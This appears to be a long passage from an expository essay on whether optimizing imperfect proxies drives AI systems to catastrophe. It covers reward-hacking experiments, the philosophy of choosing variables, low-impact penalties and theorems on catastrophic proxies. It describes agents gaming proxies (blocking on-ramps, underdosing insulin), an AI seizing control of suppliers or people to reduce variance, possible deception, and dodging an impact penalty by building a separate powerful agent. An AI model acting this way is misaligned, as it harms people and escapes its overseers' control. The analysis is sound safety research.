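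As one reply noted, the fear of hidden adversaries can also justify any course of action, because we can always imagine a powerful observer who punishes all the others. Another commenter expected cautious AIs to lose to a reckless rival, in which case the behaviour of the least careful AI may matter more than that of most AIs.

Another proposal was to avoid such agents by giving AI systems short, separate tasks, such as designing a factory layout, and clearing their memory after each one. Others doubted that most valuable work can be divided this way, or that developers would keep such restrictions if the limits made systems less capable.

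PonPonPon suggests asking whether a state is reversible instead of whether its values are extreme. The advantage is that whether an agent can get back from one state to another depends on what its actions do, not on which variables we use to describe the states. Reversibility is also a different property from extremeness, since a broken glass is hard to restore even if its weight, temperature and position are all ordinary. But PonPonPon acknowledges that the whole universe probably never returns to exactly the same state. We can only ask whether some part of it returns, at some level of detail, so we still have to choose which features count.

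### Aiming for an ordinary value

Uncertainty can also give an agent a reason to seek more control. The AI from the earlier example, which should keep widget production v at 15, has an average score of −variance − (mean − 15)². To see why, write v = m + e, where m is the average and e is a random error that averages zero. Then

(v − 15)² = (m − 15)² + 2(m − 15)e + e².

The middle term averages zero, because e does, and the average of e² is the variance of v.

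Suppose production averages 15 with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 3. The score is −9. With some spare machines, the AI might cut the standard deviation to 1 and raise the score to −1. If it also took control of its suppliers and cut the standard deviation to 0.1, the score would be −0.01. Production stays close to 15 throughout, and no single day's figure would look strange to an inspector. But the variance is now 900 times smaller, much lower than an ordinary factory achieves.

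The AI will even accept a less accurate average in exchange for tighter control. An average of 14 with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores −1.01, which beats an average of exactly 15 with a standard deviation of 3.

Smooth scores other than the square also penalize spread near the peak if they have a single rounded peak at 15, because they fall off on both sides. If the AI instead scores 1 for production between 14 and 16 and 0 otherwise, it gains by raising the probability that production lands in that range, like the agent that had to fill a cauldron.

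We can also describe the AI without mentioning variance, as minimizing the average squared error. Production is ordinary while the error is close to the end of its range, as with the office temperature and its distance from 20 °C.

How dangerous this is depends on where the remaining variance comes from and what it takes to remove it. A factory can reduce variation harmlessly by servicing its machines. The gains from reducing variance also shrink quickly. Once the variance is 0.01, removing all of it would raise the score by only 0.01, so even a small penalty for interfering with other people could outweigh the benefit. But the score −(v − 15)² contains no such penalty, so if people are a source of variation and the AI can control or remove them, the objective does not discourage it from doing so.

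### Penalizing unusual behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a practical way to keep an agent from exploiting a faulty proxy. They start with a base policy that behaves acceptably, such as a model of how people drive. They call a proxy reasonable if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does.

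In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys because the two go together in normal driving. But an agent that optimizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps with its cars, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps stop. Waiting time on the ramps, which the proxy leaves out, becomes arbitrarily long, much as Russell would expect.

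Developers often keep an optimized agent close to a base policy by penalizing differences in action probabilities. This can fail when small differences accumulate. Suppose an action leads to a bad state the agent can't leave. If the agent takes this action with a probability of 0.1% per hour, it has a 90% chance of avoiding the state for 100 hours. At 1% per hour, the chance is only 37%. Changing the action probability by less than one percentage point therefore greatly changes the agent's expected time in the bad state.

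Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation of diabetes patients. The proxy emphasized the cost of insulin, and the optimized policy gave slightly less insulin at each step. Its actions looked very similar to the base policy's, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

They therefore penalize differences in occupancy measures, using the chi-squared divergence

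χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀,

where μ₀ is the base policy's occupancy measure and the sum covers all pairs of states and actions. Suppose the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is r, and the new policy never visits a pair that the base policy never visits. If we measure improvements in standard deviations under the base policy, they proved that

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

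The proof uses the difference between the proxy and r times the true reward, with both in standard units. Under the base policy, this difference has mean zero and variance 1 − r². Moving to the new policy can raise its mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the result. For example, if r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy improves by 0.9, the true reward improves by at least 0.375. With the same r, if χ² = 4 and the proxy improves by 1, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward isn't guaranteed to improve.

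No similar guarantee is possible for penalties on action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for almost any such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalized score but lowers the true reward.

They compared the methods in five environments. Besides traffic and glucose, these were a pandemic simulation whose proxy ignores the political damage from lockdowns, a chatbot trained on a weak model of human preferences, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best strength found for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

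| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on occupancy measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same method |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the base policy in every environment. Penalizing action probabilities prevented this collapse but didn't improve on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulations. Penalizing occupancy measures improved on the base policy in all four environments where the two penalties differ. They are equivalent for the chatbot because its interaction ends after one response, which therefore can't lead to an unusual later state. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for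 language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out two weaknesses in these results. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which designers usually can't do. Their agents also still sometimes visit states and actions that the base policy never reaches. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward there, so that reward could be arbitrarily bad. In theory, the penalty for such visits is unlimited, but in practice a neural network estimates the occupancy ratios, and the original method trained this network too little.

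Liu and colleagues instead train the agent against the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the traffic simulation, the agent trained with the original method spent about 0.04% of its time in situations unknown to the base policy. Training the estimating network more thoroughly halved this share, and the new method reduced it to zero. The worst-case reward, which the new method is designed to improve, rose from about −19,600 to −268 on a scale where the base policy scores 0. The worst-case calculation leaves out the unknown situations.

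Results on the true reward were more mixed. The original method did better in traffic (−666 against −750, with −1,004 for the base policy) and with the tomatoes, while the new one did better in the pandemic simulation and slightly better for glucose. Protecting against the worst possible reward can lower performance when the actual reward is milder.

Both methods also limit how much an agent can improve. If the base policy spends 0.01% of its time in some excellent state, an agent that spends half its time there has a χ² of about 2,500, however good the state is.

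The chi-squared penalty replaces "extreme" with "unusual compared with the base policy". A change of variables doesn't affect it, because it uses only the probabilities of whole states and actions. But it does depend on which states we distinguish. Suppose the base policy keeps a room at 10, 20 and 30 °C for 40%, 50% and 10% of the time, and a new policy changes this to 10%, 50% and 40%. The χ² over states alone is 1.125. If we record only whether the room is at 20 °C, χ² is 0, because both policies keep it there half the time.

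## Which variables should be used to describe the world

As we saw, every state of the world is extreme in at least one variable, such as distance from that state. Counting the variables in which a state is extreme doesn't separate extreme states from ordinary ones either. The railway junction with two trains has four states, which can be ranked from lowest to highest without ties in 24 ways. Each state is at the top of six rankings and at the bottom of six, so it is extreme in half of them. If we accept every variable, a crash is therefore no more extreme than both trains going straight. With N states, each is extreme in 2/N of the rankings.

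The corner-solution argument therefore needs a reason to prefer some variables to others. Twentieth-century philosophers of science looked for such a reason when they asked which patterns we can expect to continue and which false theories are close to the truth.

### Grue emeralds and Minnesotan weather

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both patterns equally well. But an emerald first examined after t will be green if the green pattern continues and blue if the grue pattern does.

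Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition does so depends on which words we start with. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", which also mentions a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that the two languages are perfectly symmetrical, so we can't use grammar or meaning to decide which words to use for predictions.

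One person records an emerald's colour and whether anyone examined it before t. Another records whether it is grue or bleen, and also whether anyone examined it before t. Either pair of answers determines the other, so the second pair is a reparameterization of the first. Whether the emerald is grue depends on both variables in the first pair.

Goodman's solution was to prefer words that are better entrenched, meaning that people have used them in more past predictions. This is a fair description of what people do, but it makes the right variables depend on the history of a language, which an optimizer need not share.

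In the 1970s, David Miller used a similar trick against the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument with an example about the weather. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and we judge forecasts by how many of these three things they get wrong. Now call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and we can count errors in those terms instead.

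| Forecast | Errors in hot, rainy, windy | Errors in hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| A: cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| B: cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| C: cold, dry, calm | 3 | 1 |

A is the best of the three by the first count because it has only the temperature wrong. But since it has the rain and wind right, it also has both links between temperature and the other two wrong, which makes it the worst by the second count. We can't dismiss the new words as artificial combinations on logical grounds, because "rainy" can be defined as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", just as "Minnesotan" can be defined as "hot if and only if rainy".

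One response, from the philosopher Pavel Tichý, is that the two vocabularies describe different possibilities. Forecast A is next to the truth in the first vocabulary, where it differs in one respect, and as far from the truth as possible in the second, where it differs in every respect. If a possibility's distances from others are part of what makes it the possibility it is, then "hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan" are different possibilities, and the two distances do not contradict each other.

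This response has a serious drawback. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position or with mass and momentum, and on Tichý's view the two versions might not be comparable. The response is even less attractive for optimizers, because the farmer's plan is still the same plan when described in her supplier's terms.

### Natural properties

In the 1980s, David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a perfectly natural property really resemble each other, and other properties are natural to the degree that we can define them simply in terms of perfectly natural ones. On this view, "grue" is a poor word because a green emerald examined today and a blue one examined after t are both grue but need not resemble each other in any relevant way. Similarity to one particular state of the world is also a poor variable, because defining it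 requires specifying that whole state.

The philosopher David Armstrong held that science has to discover which properties are genuine. Our best guess at them would come from the basic terms of fundamental physics, such as mass. This view has the advantage that the right variables don't depend on anyone's language or interests.

The Stanford Encyclopedia considers the objection that if we don't know which properties are natural, we can't estimate how close a theory is to the truth. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. If "hot", "rainy" and "windy" are the right terms, forecast A is certainly closer to the truth than forecast B, because they differ only about rain. If the right terms are "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", we can't be sure. A defender can reply that evidence may also help us find the natural properties, for instance by showing which ones play a role in causation.

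Another difficulty is that physicists often describe the same thing in several ways. Suppose two balls of equal mass can each be anywhere on a 10-metre track. The first is at the 10-metre end and the second is in the middle, so the first ball's position is at its maximum. A physicist might instead use the balls' centre of mass, which is 7.5 metres along, and the first position minus the second, which is 5 metres and can range from −10 to 10. Neither of these values is extreme. Both descriptions use legitimate physical quantities, and the one based on the centre of mass is often more convenient.

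Fundamental physics also doesn't directly describe most of what people care about. Any definition of a community's well-being in terms of particles would be enormously long. If a variable's naturalness depends on the length of such a definition, well-being may be little more natural than the strange variables we wanted to exclude.

### Variables we can change separately

In medicine and the social sciences, people choose variables largely to find out what causes what. The philosopher James Woodward and others think we should treat a variable as a cause only if we can make sense of intervening on it. Dong (2022) develops this idea in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. The intervention need not be feasible. Nobody can double the distance to the Moon, but Newton's laws determine what this would do to the tides.

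Cholesterol shows how a variable can fail the test. There are two main kinds, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A researcher who doesn't know this might measure only the total. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a hypothetical population with these risks:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
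| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Given how common each combination is in the example, the average risk is about 48%. Bringing someone's total to "medium" could reduce the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on how we do it. A randomized trial would not reveal this problem, because it would produce a single figure for whatever diet or drug the researchers used.

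The best and worst outcomes both have medium total cholesterol, with HDL and LDL at opposite ends of their ranges. Someone who watched only the total would see nothing extreme in either case. An optimizer told only to bring the total to medium would rate a 10% risk and an 80% risk equally. This is a strong argument for using HDL and LDL, and it doesn't depend on which variables have longer names or definitions.

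But whether a variable passes the test depends on the effect we are studying. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, regardless of how the total is made up. Total cholesterol is then a good variable for predicting heart disease, but still a bad one for predicting another disease that depends on HDL alone. Dong concludes that choosing causal variables is highly pragmatic and that the aims of a study matter.

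The test also has trouble when two complete descriptions compete. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers two particles on a line, at positions p and q. We can describe them equally well by

c = 2p + q

d = p + 2q.

Suppose p = 2 and q = 3, so that c = 7 and d = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes both new variables, c to 3 and d to 6. Likewise, lowering c to 4 while holding d at 8 changes both positions, from (2, 3) to (0, 4). The relation is symmetrical, as it was for grue and for the weather, so the effect of the first intervention doesn't show that the positions are the real variables.

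Here we can break the tie because the particles are in different places. Changing c alone would require someone to move both at the same moment by coordinated amounts, and no signal can travel between them fast enough to do this reliably in response to where they are. But Spirtes points out that many important quantities have no separate locations. A country's GDP and inflation rate, for instance, are both properties of the whole economy. The interventions people carry out also don't always match the variables that seem most basic. One drug might lower LDL alone, while another lowers total cholesterol and leaves the difference between the two kinds unchanged.

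Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models, a widely used class in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. Eberhardt considers whether the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler causal systems, could single out one set of variables, and finds that the difficulty is quite general. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects more broadly that Woodward's account of explanation does not effectively constrain the variables it relies on. Woodward first defined causation relative to a chosen set of variables and later removed this relativity, but *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the original version.

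The ability to change variables separately matters in its own right for the corner-solution argument, because resource requirements determine which variables to list only if each variable also has its own lower bound. This criterion does not settle whether the relevant abilities are the AI's or ours.

### Summaries that matter at a distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room, or someone who comes back an hour later, can learn almost nothing about where each one was. At that distance, only a few quantities still matter, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most systems are like this, that everyday human concepts are largely such summaries, and that many other minds would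 find the same ones.

If this is right, an AI wouldn't need to share our history to share our concepts, and we could discard most artificial variables. For example, similarity to the exact arrangement of molecules in the room at noon is a legitimate function of the state, but no one can recover it from far away.

In later work with David Lorell, Wentworth made part of this precise with the idea of a natural latent. Suppose we have two long series of tosses of the same biased coin, whose bias we don't know. If we learned the bias, seeing one series would no longer help us predict the other. We can also recover the bias almost exactly from either series alone. For two parts, a natural latent is a summary with both of these properties, like the bias here.

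Two observers who agree on the probabilities of everything they can see must have equivalent summaries of this kind. When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is short:

1. Let S and T be the two observers' summaries. Since we can recover T from either part, there is a function f of the first part and a function g of the second part that both equal T.
2. Once we know S, the two parts are independent, so f and g are independent too.
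3. But f and g are always equal. Two quantities can be both equal and independent only if they have no remaining uncertainty. So once we know S, we know T.
4. The same argument with the summaries swapped shows that T determines S.

This is an impressive result, but two parameterizations of the same problem also determine each other. The theorem establishes what information a good summary contains, and we can still choose which variables express it.

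A gas shows why this matters. Take one mole of helium, and suppose we can set its energy U anywhere from 3,000 to 6,000 joules and its volume V anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04 cubic metres. Its pressure is

P = 2U / (3V),

and its temperature is proportional to U. Energy and volume determine temperature and pressure, and vice versa, so either pair is an equally good summary. If an optimizer sets energy and volume to their maximums, the pressure is 100,000 pascals. The possible pressures run from 50,000 to 200,000, so this is only a third of the way up. In one natural summary both variables are extreme, and in the other only temperature is.

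The definition also assumes a division of the world into parts, such as the two series of tosses. Another division might have a different natural latent or none. People also care about some things that leave few traces. Suffering that someone never tells anyone about may have almost no effect at a distance, but it is no less bad.

### The quantities people value

We could use the variables people care about, as the second half of Russell's claim does. People care whether there is oxygen, for example, but not whether the world is as similar as possible to some arbitrary state.

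The argument assumes that a list of everything people value exists, but designers don't have to be able to write it. If they could, they would put everything on it in the objective. The argument is still useful when they can't, because we can know that an objective leaves out something important without being able to say everything it leaves out.

A harder problem is that knowing exactly which states people prefer doesn't tell us which variables to list. Suppose one person values happiness and beauty equally, as in Neth's example, and another values a single quantity equal to the sum of the two. They would make the same choice in every case. If an optimizer maximizes happiness alone, beauty falls to its minimum, while the sum ends up at almost two-thirds of its maximum. Both people are equally disappointed, but only for the first is something valuable at an extreme.

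The lists of variables that people write down also depend on what they can currently do. A reader of *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, gives the example of owning land. Traditionally, a landowner's property extended upward indefinitely. Nobody needed to decide how far until aeroplanes could fly over it, and people then revised the concept of ownership to better serve their other interests. Height was already part of every description of the world, but it became important to ownership only when someone could use it. A powerful optimizer could affect many quantities that nobody has yet had a reason to mention.

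### Penalties for changing the world

Designers who can't list everything people value might instead discourage an AI from changing the world more than necessary. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review attempts to do this. The hope is that "don't change much" is easier to specify than the whole of human values. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's overall objective as

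U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R measures the impact on the world, and μ sets how much the impact counts. They give u an upper limit, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous success.

Any such penalty needs a baseline. If the baseline is the world as it was when the AI started, the AI has a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything. If it is the world in which the AI never acted, the AI may try to undo its own past actions, even when people have come to depend on them. If it is the world in which the AI stops acting now, a self-driving car halfway round a bend would compare its options with a crash.

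Even with a baseline, the AI needs a way to measure how different two outcomes are, and this brings back the choice of variables.

#### A distance in any model

One idea is to give the AI a rule that measures the distance between two outcomes in whatever model of the world it uses. If its model contains atoms, the rule might add up how far they move. If the AI later replaces atoms with something more fundamental, the rule would still have to produce a sensible distance. Otherwise the penalty might drop to zero as soon as the model no longer contained atoms.

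A physically natural measure of distance can be absurd in human terms. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI that realizes its actions will slightly alter the planets' orbits over a billion years. If we measure impact as mass multiplied by the distance it moves, this would be far worse than killing everyone. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so moving it by a millimetre gives 6 × 10²¹ kilogram-metres. All people together have a mass of roughly 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, so moving everyone 1,000 kilometres gives only 4 × 10¹⁷ kilogram-metres, about 15,000 times less.

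A reader of Turner's essay suggests that the AI's own model would settle which variables to use. A useful agent ignores the air it displaces as it moves, but it has to represent people in detail if they can affect its plans. However, the agent could model people in detail as obstacles without giving them the importance they give themselves. We would still have to choose how much each kind of change counts.

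#### Billions of ordinary facts

Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world with a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that with millions or billions of these variables, an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. The AI itself would estimate how its existence affects the variables, so the designers would not have to measure them.

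The simplest penalty of this kind is based on the largest change in any variable, and Naiff and Goel give a formula for it. The farm example shows what is wrong with this penalty. If the baseline is 10 hectares of wheat, one possible change is to replace a hectare of wheat with potatoes, and another is to leave 1.5 hectares unplanted. As before, a hectare of wheat needs 1 unit each of water and fertilizer, and a hectare of potatoes needs 2 units of water and 3 of fertilizer.

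| Change | Largest change in a crop's area | Largest change in water or fertilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 1 hectare of wheat with potatoes | 1 | 2 |
| Leave 1.5 hectares unplanted | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An AI that minimized this penalty would plant the potatoes if its designers had listed crops and leave land empty if they had listed supplies. Miller's reversal therefore changes what the AI does.

Armstrong and Levinstein's own formula avoids this particular problem. They group together all worlds in which every listed variable has the same value. The penalty is

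R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|,

where V is a complete set of values for the listed variables, "on" and "off" refer to whether the AI was switched on, and we take the largest difference over all such sets. If we replace the crops with water and fertilizer, exactly the same worlds stay together, so R doesn't change.

But R depends heavily on how finely we describe the world. Suppose there are 100 switches, each equally likely to be on or off if the AI did not exist. The AI ensures that the first is on and leaves the rest alone. If we list only the first switch, the probability that it is on rises from 1/2 to 1, so R is 1/2. If we list all 100, every pattern has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ without the AI. With the AI, each pattern is either impossible or twice as likely, so R is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Adding variables was meant to make the penalty stricter, but here it reduces the penalty to almost zero.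 Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula could also work. A version that added up the differences instead of taking the largest would not shrink in this way.

The designers also have to decide how to divide continuous variables into intervals, and which variables to leave out. For example, they can't include the AI's own electricity use, because it directly shows whether the AI is on. They could include the county's total use if the AI's share is too small to notice.

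Armstrong and Levinstein face the grue problem as well. They consider an AI that learns what "low impact" means in situations where a second AI is off, and then applies the concept when the second AI is on. One concept that fits everything it has learned is "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". People can see that this is the wrong generalization, but no easy rule excludes all such concepts.

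#### Reachable states

A different approach asks what an action makes impossible. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability. For each possible state, we compare how easily the AI could reach it from the baseline with how easily it could reach it from the actual outcome. We ignore any improvements and average the losses over all states. Naiff and Goel write this as

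d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0),

where b is the baseline, x is the outcome, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; s) is a number from 0 to 1 that is lower if the agent needs more steps to get from x to s, and 0 if it can never get there.

Like PonPonPon's question about whether a state is reversible, this measure depends on which states we treat as distinct, but not on which variables we use.

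Suppose an agent can break a glass but not repair it. For simplicity, we ignore the time it takes to get from state to state, so R is 1 if the agent can reach a state and 0 if it can't. With two states, intact and broken, breaking the glass makes one of them unreachable, and the penalty is 1/2. Now suppose we distinguish ten arrangements of the broken pieces, and the agent can move freely between them. There are now 11 states, breaking the glass still makes only one unreachable, and the penalty falls to 1/11. If we instead distinguish ten places where the intact glass could stand and treat all the broken arrangements as one state, breaking the glass makes ten of the 11 states unreachable, and the penalty is 10/11.

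| States we distinguish | Penalty for breaking the glass |
|---|---|
| 1 intact, 1 broken | 1/2 |
| 1 intact, 10 broken | 1/11 |
| 10 intact, 1 broken | 10/11 |

We could give some states more weight than others to correct for this, but the weights would then have to express which differences matter.

#### The ability to achieve goals

Turner's essay argues that impact is a change in our ability to get what we want, which all these comparisons of world states miss. If you lose your keys or get locked in a room, the world as a whole hardly changes, but you can do much less of what you wanted. One reader points out that a large physical change can also make no difference to you. Moving a pile of money from your house to the Moon matters to you, but moving it much farther, from the Moon to another star, doesn't, because you couldn't reach it in either place.

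This account explains why people find some events important, and it doesn't by itself say how to build an AI. A related method gives the AI a set of extra goals and penalizes any action that makes them much easier or harder to achieve than doing nothing would. Naiff and Goel give the penalty as

Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ |Qᵢ(∅)|,

where Qᵢ(a) is how well the AI could achieve goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(∅) is how well it could achieve the same goal after doing nothing. The method penalizes increases as well as decreases so that the AI has a reason not to accumulate power.

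Changing the variables doesn't change the penalty, as long as we translate the goals and everything else to match. The description "can't be ridiculous", in Turner's words, such as one that treats the whole world as a single state, but it can otherwise take any form that represents what we care about. This requirement is much weaker than those of the other measures.

The designers still have to choose the goals and their units. Suppose doing nothing would let the AI score 10 on each of two goals. One action reduces the first score to 9, and another reduces the second to 8. The penalties are 1/20 and 2/20, so the first action looks better. If we measure the first goal in units a tenth the size, the first action reduces its score from 100 to 90. The penalties become 10/110 and 2/110, so the second action looks better.

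One of Turner's readers doubts that the approach can avoid having to learn human values, because an AI needs to understand what people want, and the concepts they use, to know what would have a large impact on them. Another replies that a slightly wrong set of extra goals may be much less dangerous than a slightly wrong main objective. This seems plausible, because killing everyone or taking over the world would probably change the AI's ability to achieve many goals, including ones its designers never thought of.

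People can also have goals about things that don't exist. Someone who believes in ghosts may want them to be happy. An AI that tries to protect this person's ability to achieve that goal could protect their belief that the ghosts are happy, which might mean deceiving the person. Or it could try to protect the ghosts' actual happiness, but nothing in the world corresponds to that.

Finally, the penalty measures what the AI itself can achieve, so it depends on what we count as part of the AI. Naiff and Goel describe how an AI that is not allowed to become more powerful could build a second, independent agent that becomes powerful instead. As long as the first AI doesn't control the second, its own abilities may hardly change, and it receives almost no penalty.

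## The argument stated without a list of variables

Nobody has found a list of variables that everyone must use to describe the world, but the worry behind Russell's claim doesn't need one. We can put it like this:

1. True utility gives every state of the world a number, and so does the proxy.
2. A powerful optimizer brings about the state with the highest proxy value it can reach.
3. That state is bad according to true utility.

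How good a state is doesn't depend on the variables we use to describe it, and neither does its proxy value. So the same state is best by the proxy in every description, and it is just as good or bad in each. This is true even after relabelings with jumps, which can move boundary points into the interior.

Without a list of variables, step 3 no longer has any support. In the corner-solution argument, competition for resources explained why the unmentioned variables fall, and a further premise, such as one of Neth's balance conditions, implied that this fall was bad. Step 3 is now only a claim about two functions, and it is false for some pairs. For example, a proxy that doubles true utility leads to the best state. To rebuild the argument, its defenders have to show that imperfect proxies can lead to bad states and that they are likely to.

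### Optimizers and catastrophic goals

Cross and colleagues take up the first of these tasks. They imagine researchers who train an agent until its value function passes some test of similarity to human values, then let it optimize the world.

An optimizer, in their definition, starts with a probability distribution that gives every part of the state space some chance. It uses a value function g and an amount of optimizing power k to produce a new distribution, and it must meet four conditions:

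- With no power, the distribution stays the same.
- More power never lowers the expected value of g.
- As power grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states where g is close to its highest value.
- The expected value of g approaches that highest value too.

The third and fourth conditions are equivalent if g is bounded. If g has no upper limit, an optimizer could meet the fourth condition without the third, by leaving most of the probability on worthless states and putting a tiny amount on better and better ones.

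The Boltzmann optimizer, for example, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kg) and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Let f be the human value function. The agent's function g is η-catastrophic if, for every optimizer and every starting distribution, the expected value of f ends up at or below η as power grows. If η is the lowest value f can take, g is called catastrophic. Because the condition must hold for every optimizer, g isn't catastrophic if a good state and a bad state both maximize g.

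### A finite world

Cross and colleagues give these values to the four states of the railway junction:

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three states out of four. If all four start out equally likely, a Boltzmann optimizer with the agent's values does the following:

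| Optimizing power k | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.006 |

With little power, the error hardly matters, because the agent also favours the state people like best.

Suppose the researchers' test allows the two functions to disagree on at most a fraction β of the N states, and people give no state the perfect value of 1. If people don't value all states equally, a catastrophic function can pass exactly when β is at least 1/N. If β is smaller, only f, the function that represents people's values, passes. Otherwise, we can copy f and change the value of the worst state to 1.

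A junction with 30 switches has about a billion states, so the researchers would have to rule out even one error in a billion.

Perfect states make the test easier to pass safely. No score can be higher than 1, so if the agent scores even one perfect state correctly, that state has the highest score or ties for it. A catastrophic function must therefore misjudge every perfect state. If f takes at least three different values, it must also misjudge at least one other state. With 10 perfect states out of 100, the researchers are then safe as long as they allow fewer than 11 errors.

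This result doesn't use attributes or coordinates, but the fraction still depends on which states we distinguish. Suppose we record 97 arrangements of the wreckage after a crash, for 100 states in all. Overrating just one of these arrangements is now enough to make the agent cause a crash, so the permitted error must be below 1% instead of 25%.

### A thin spike

Cross and colleagues consider a world with continuous variables, where states are points in an n-dimensional cube and value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. Researchers test an agent on states sampled from any probability density they like. They accept the agent if the probability that its values differ from human values by more than α is less than β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic value function passes the test.

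For example, suppose a driverless car approaches a fork in the road with a concrete barrier between the branches. Its position x runs from 0, on the left branch, to 1, on the right branch, with the barrier at 0.5. Either branch is fine, so let human value be |2x − 1|. The researchers sample positions uniformly and allow differences of more than 0.1 less than 1% of the time. We can build a catastrophic function like this:

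1. Start with the human values, but raise everything below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower everything above 0.95 to 0.95. The test ignores changes this small.
2. Between 0.498 and 0.502, add a spike that rises to 1 at the barrier.
3. Add an equally narrow dip to 0 somewhere else, such as at 0.25, because the function has to use the whole scale.

The two functions now differ by more than 0.1 only inside the spike and the dip, which together cover 0.8% of positions. The agent passes the test, but with enough optimizing power it drives into the barrier. If the test were stricter, we would use a thinner spike.

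The barrier is in the exact middle of the range, not at an extreme, and the proxy depends on the same variable as human value. The result is still as bad as possible. So an optimizer can do all the harm Russell feared without a corner solution or a variable left out of the proxy.

The theorem also holds after any continuous invertible change of variables, since we can express the spike in the new variables too. A change that stretches the road near the barrier widens the spike but doesn't change the probability that a test lands on it.

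The exception is when the researchers always test the single worst state. In that case, no function that passes can be completely catastrophic, but its spike can be right next to that state, so human value can still end up arbitrarily close to the minimum.

### Goals that mention everything

A third result does use attributes. Cross and colleagues suppose that human value increases with each attribute on a list, such as happiness, and that the agent's value function does too. The two differ only in how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another.

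One example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ones for many poor meals. It might make as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

If the feasible combinations are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier has a human value of η or less. The Pareto frontier contains the states where we can't increase one attribute without reducing another, including limits that the feasible states approach but may not reach.

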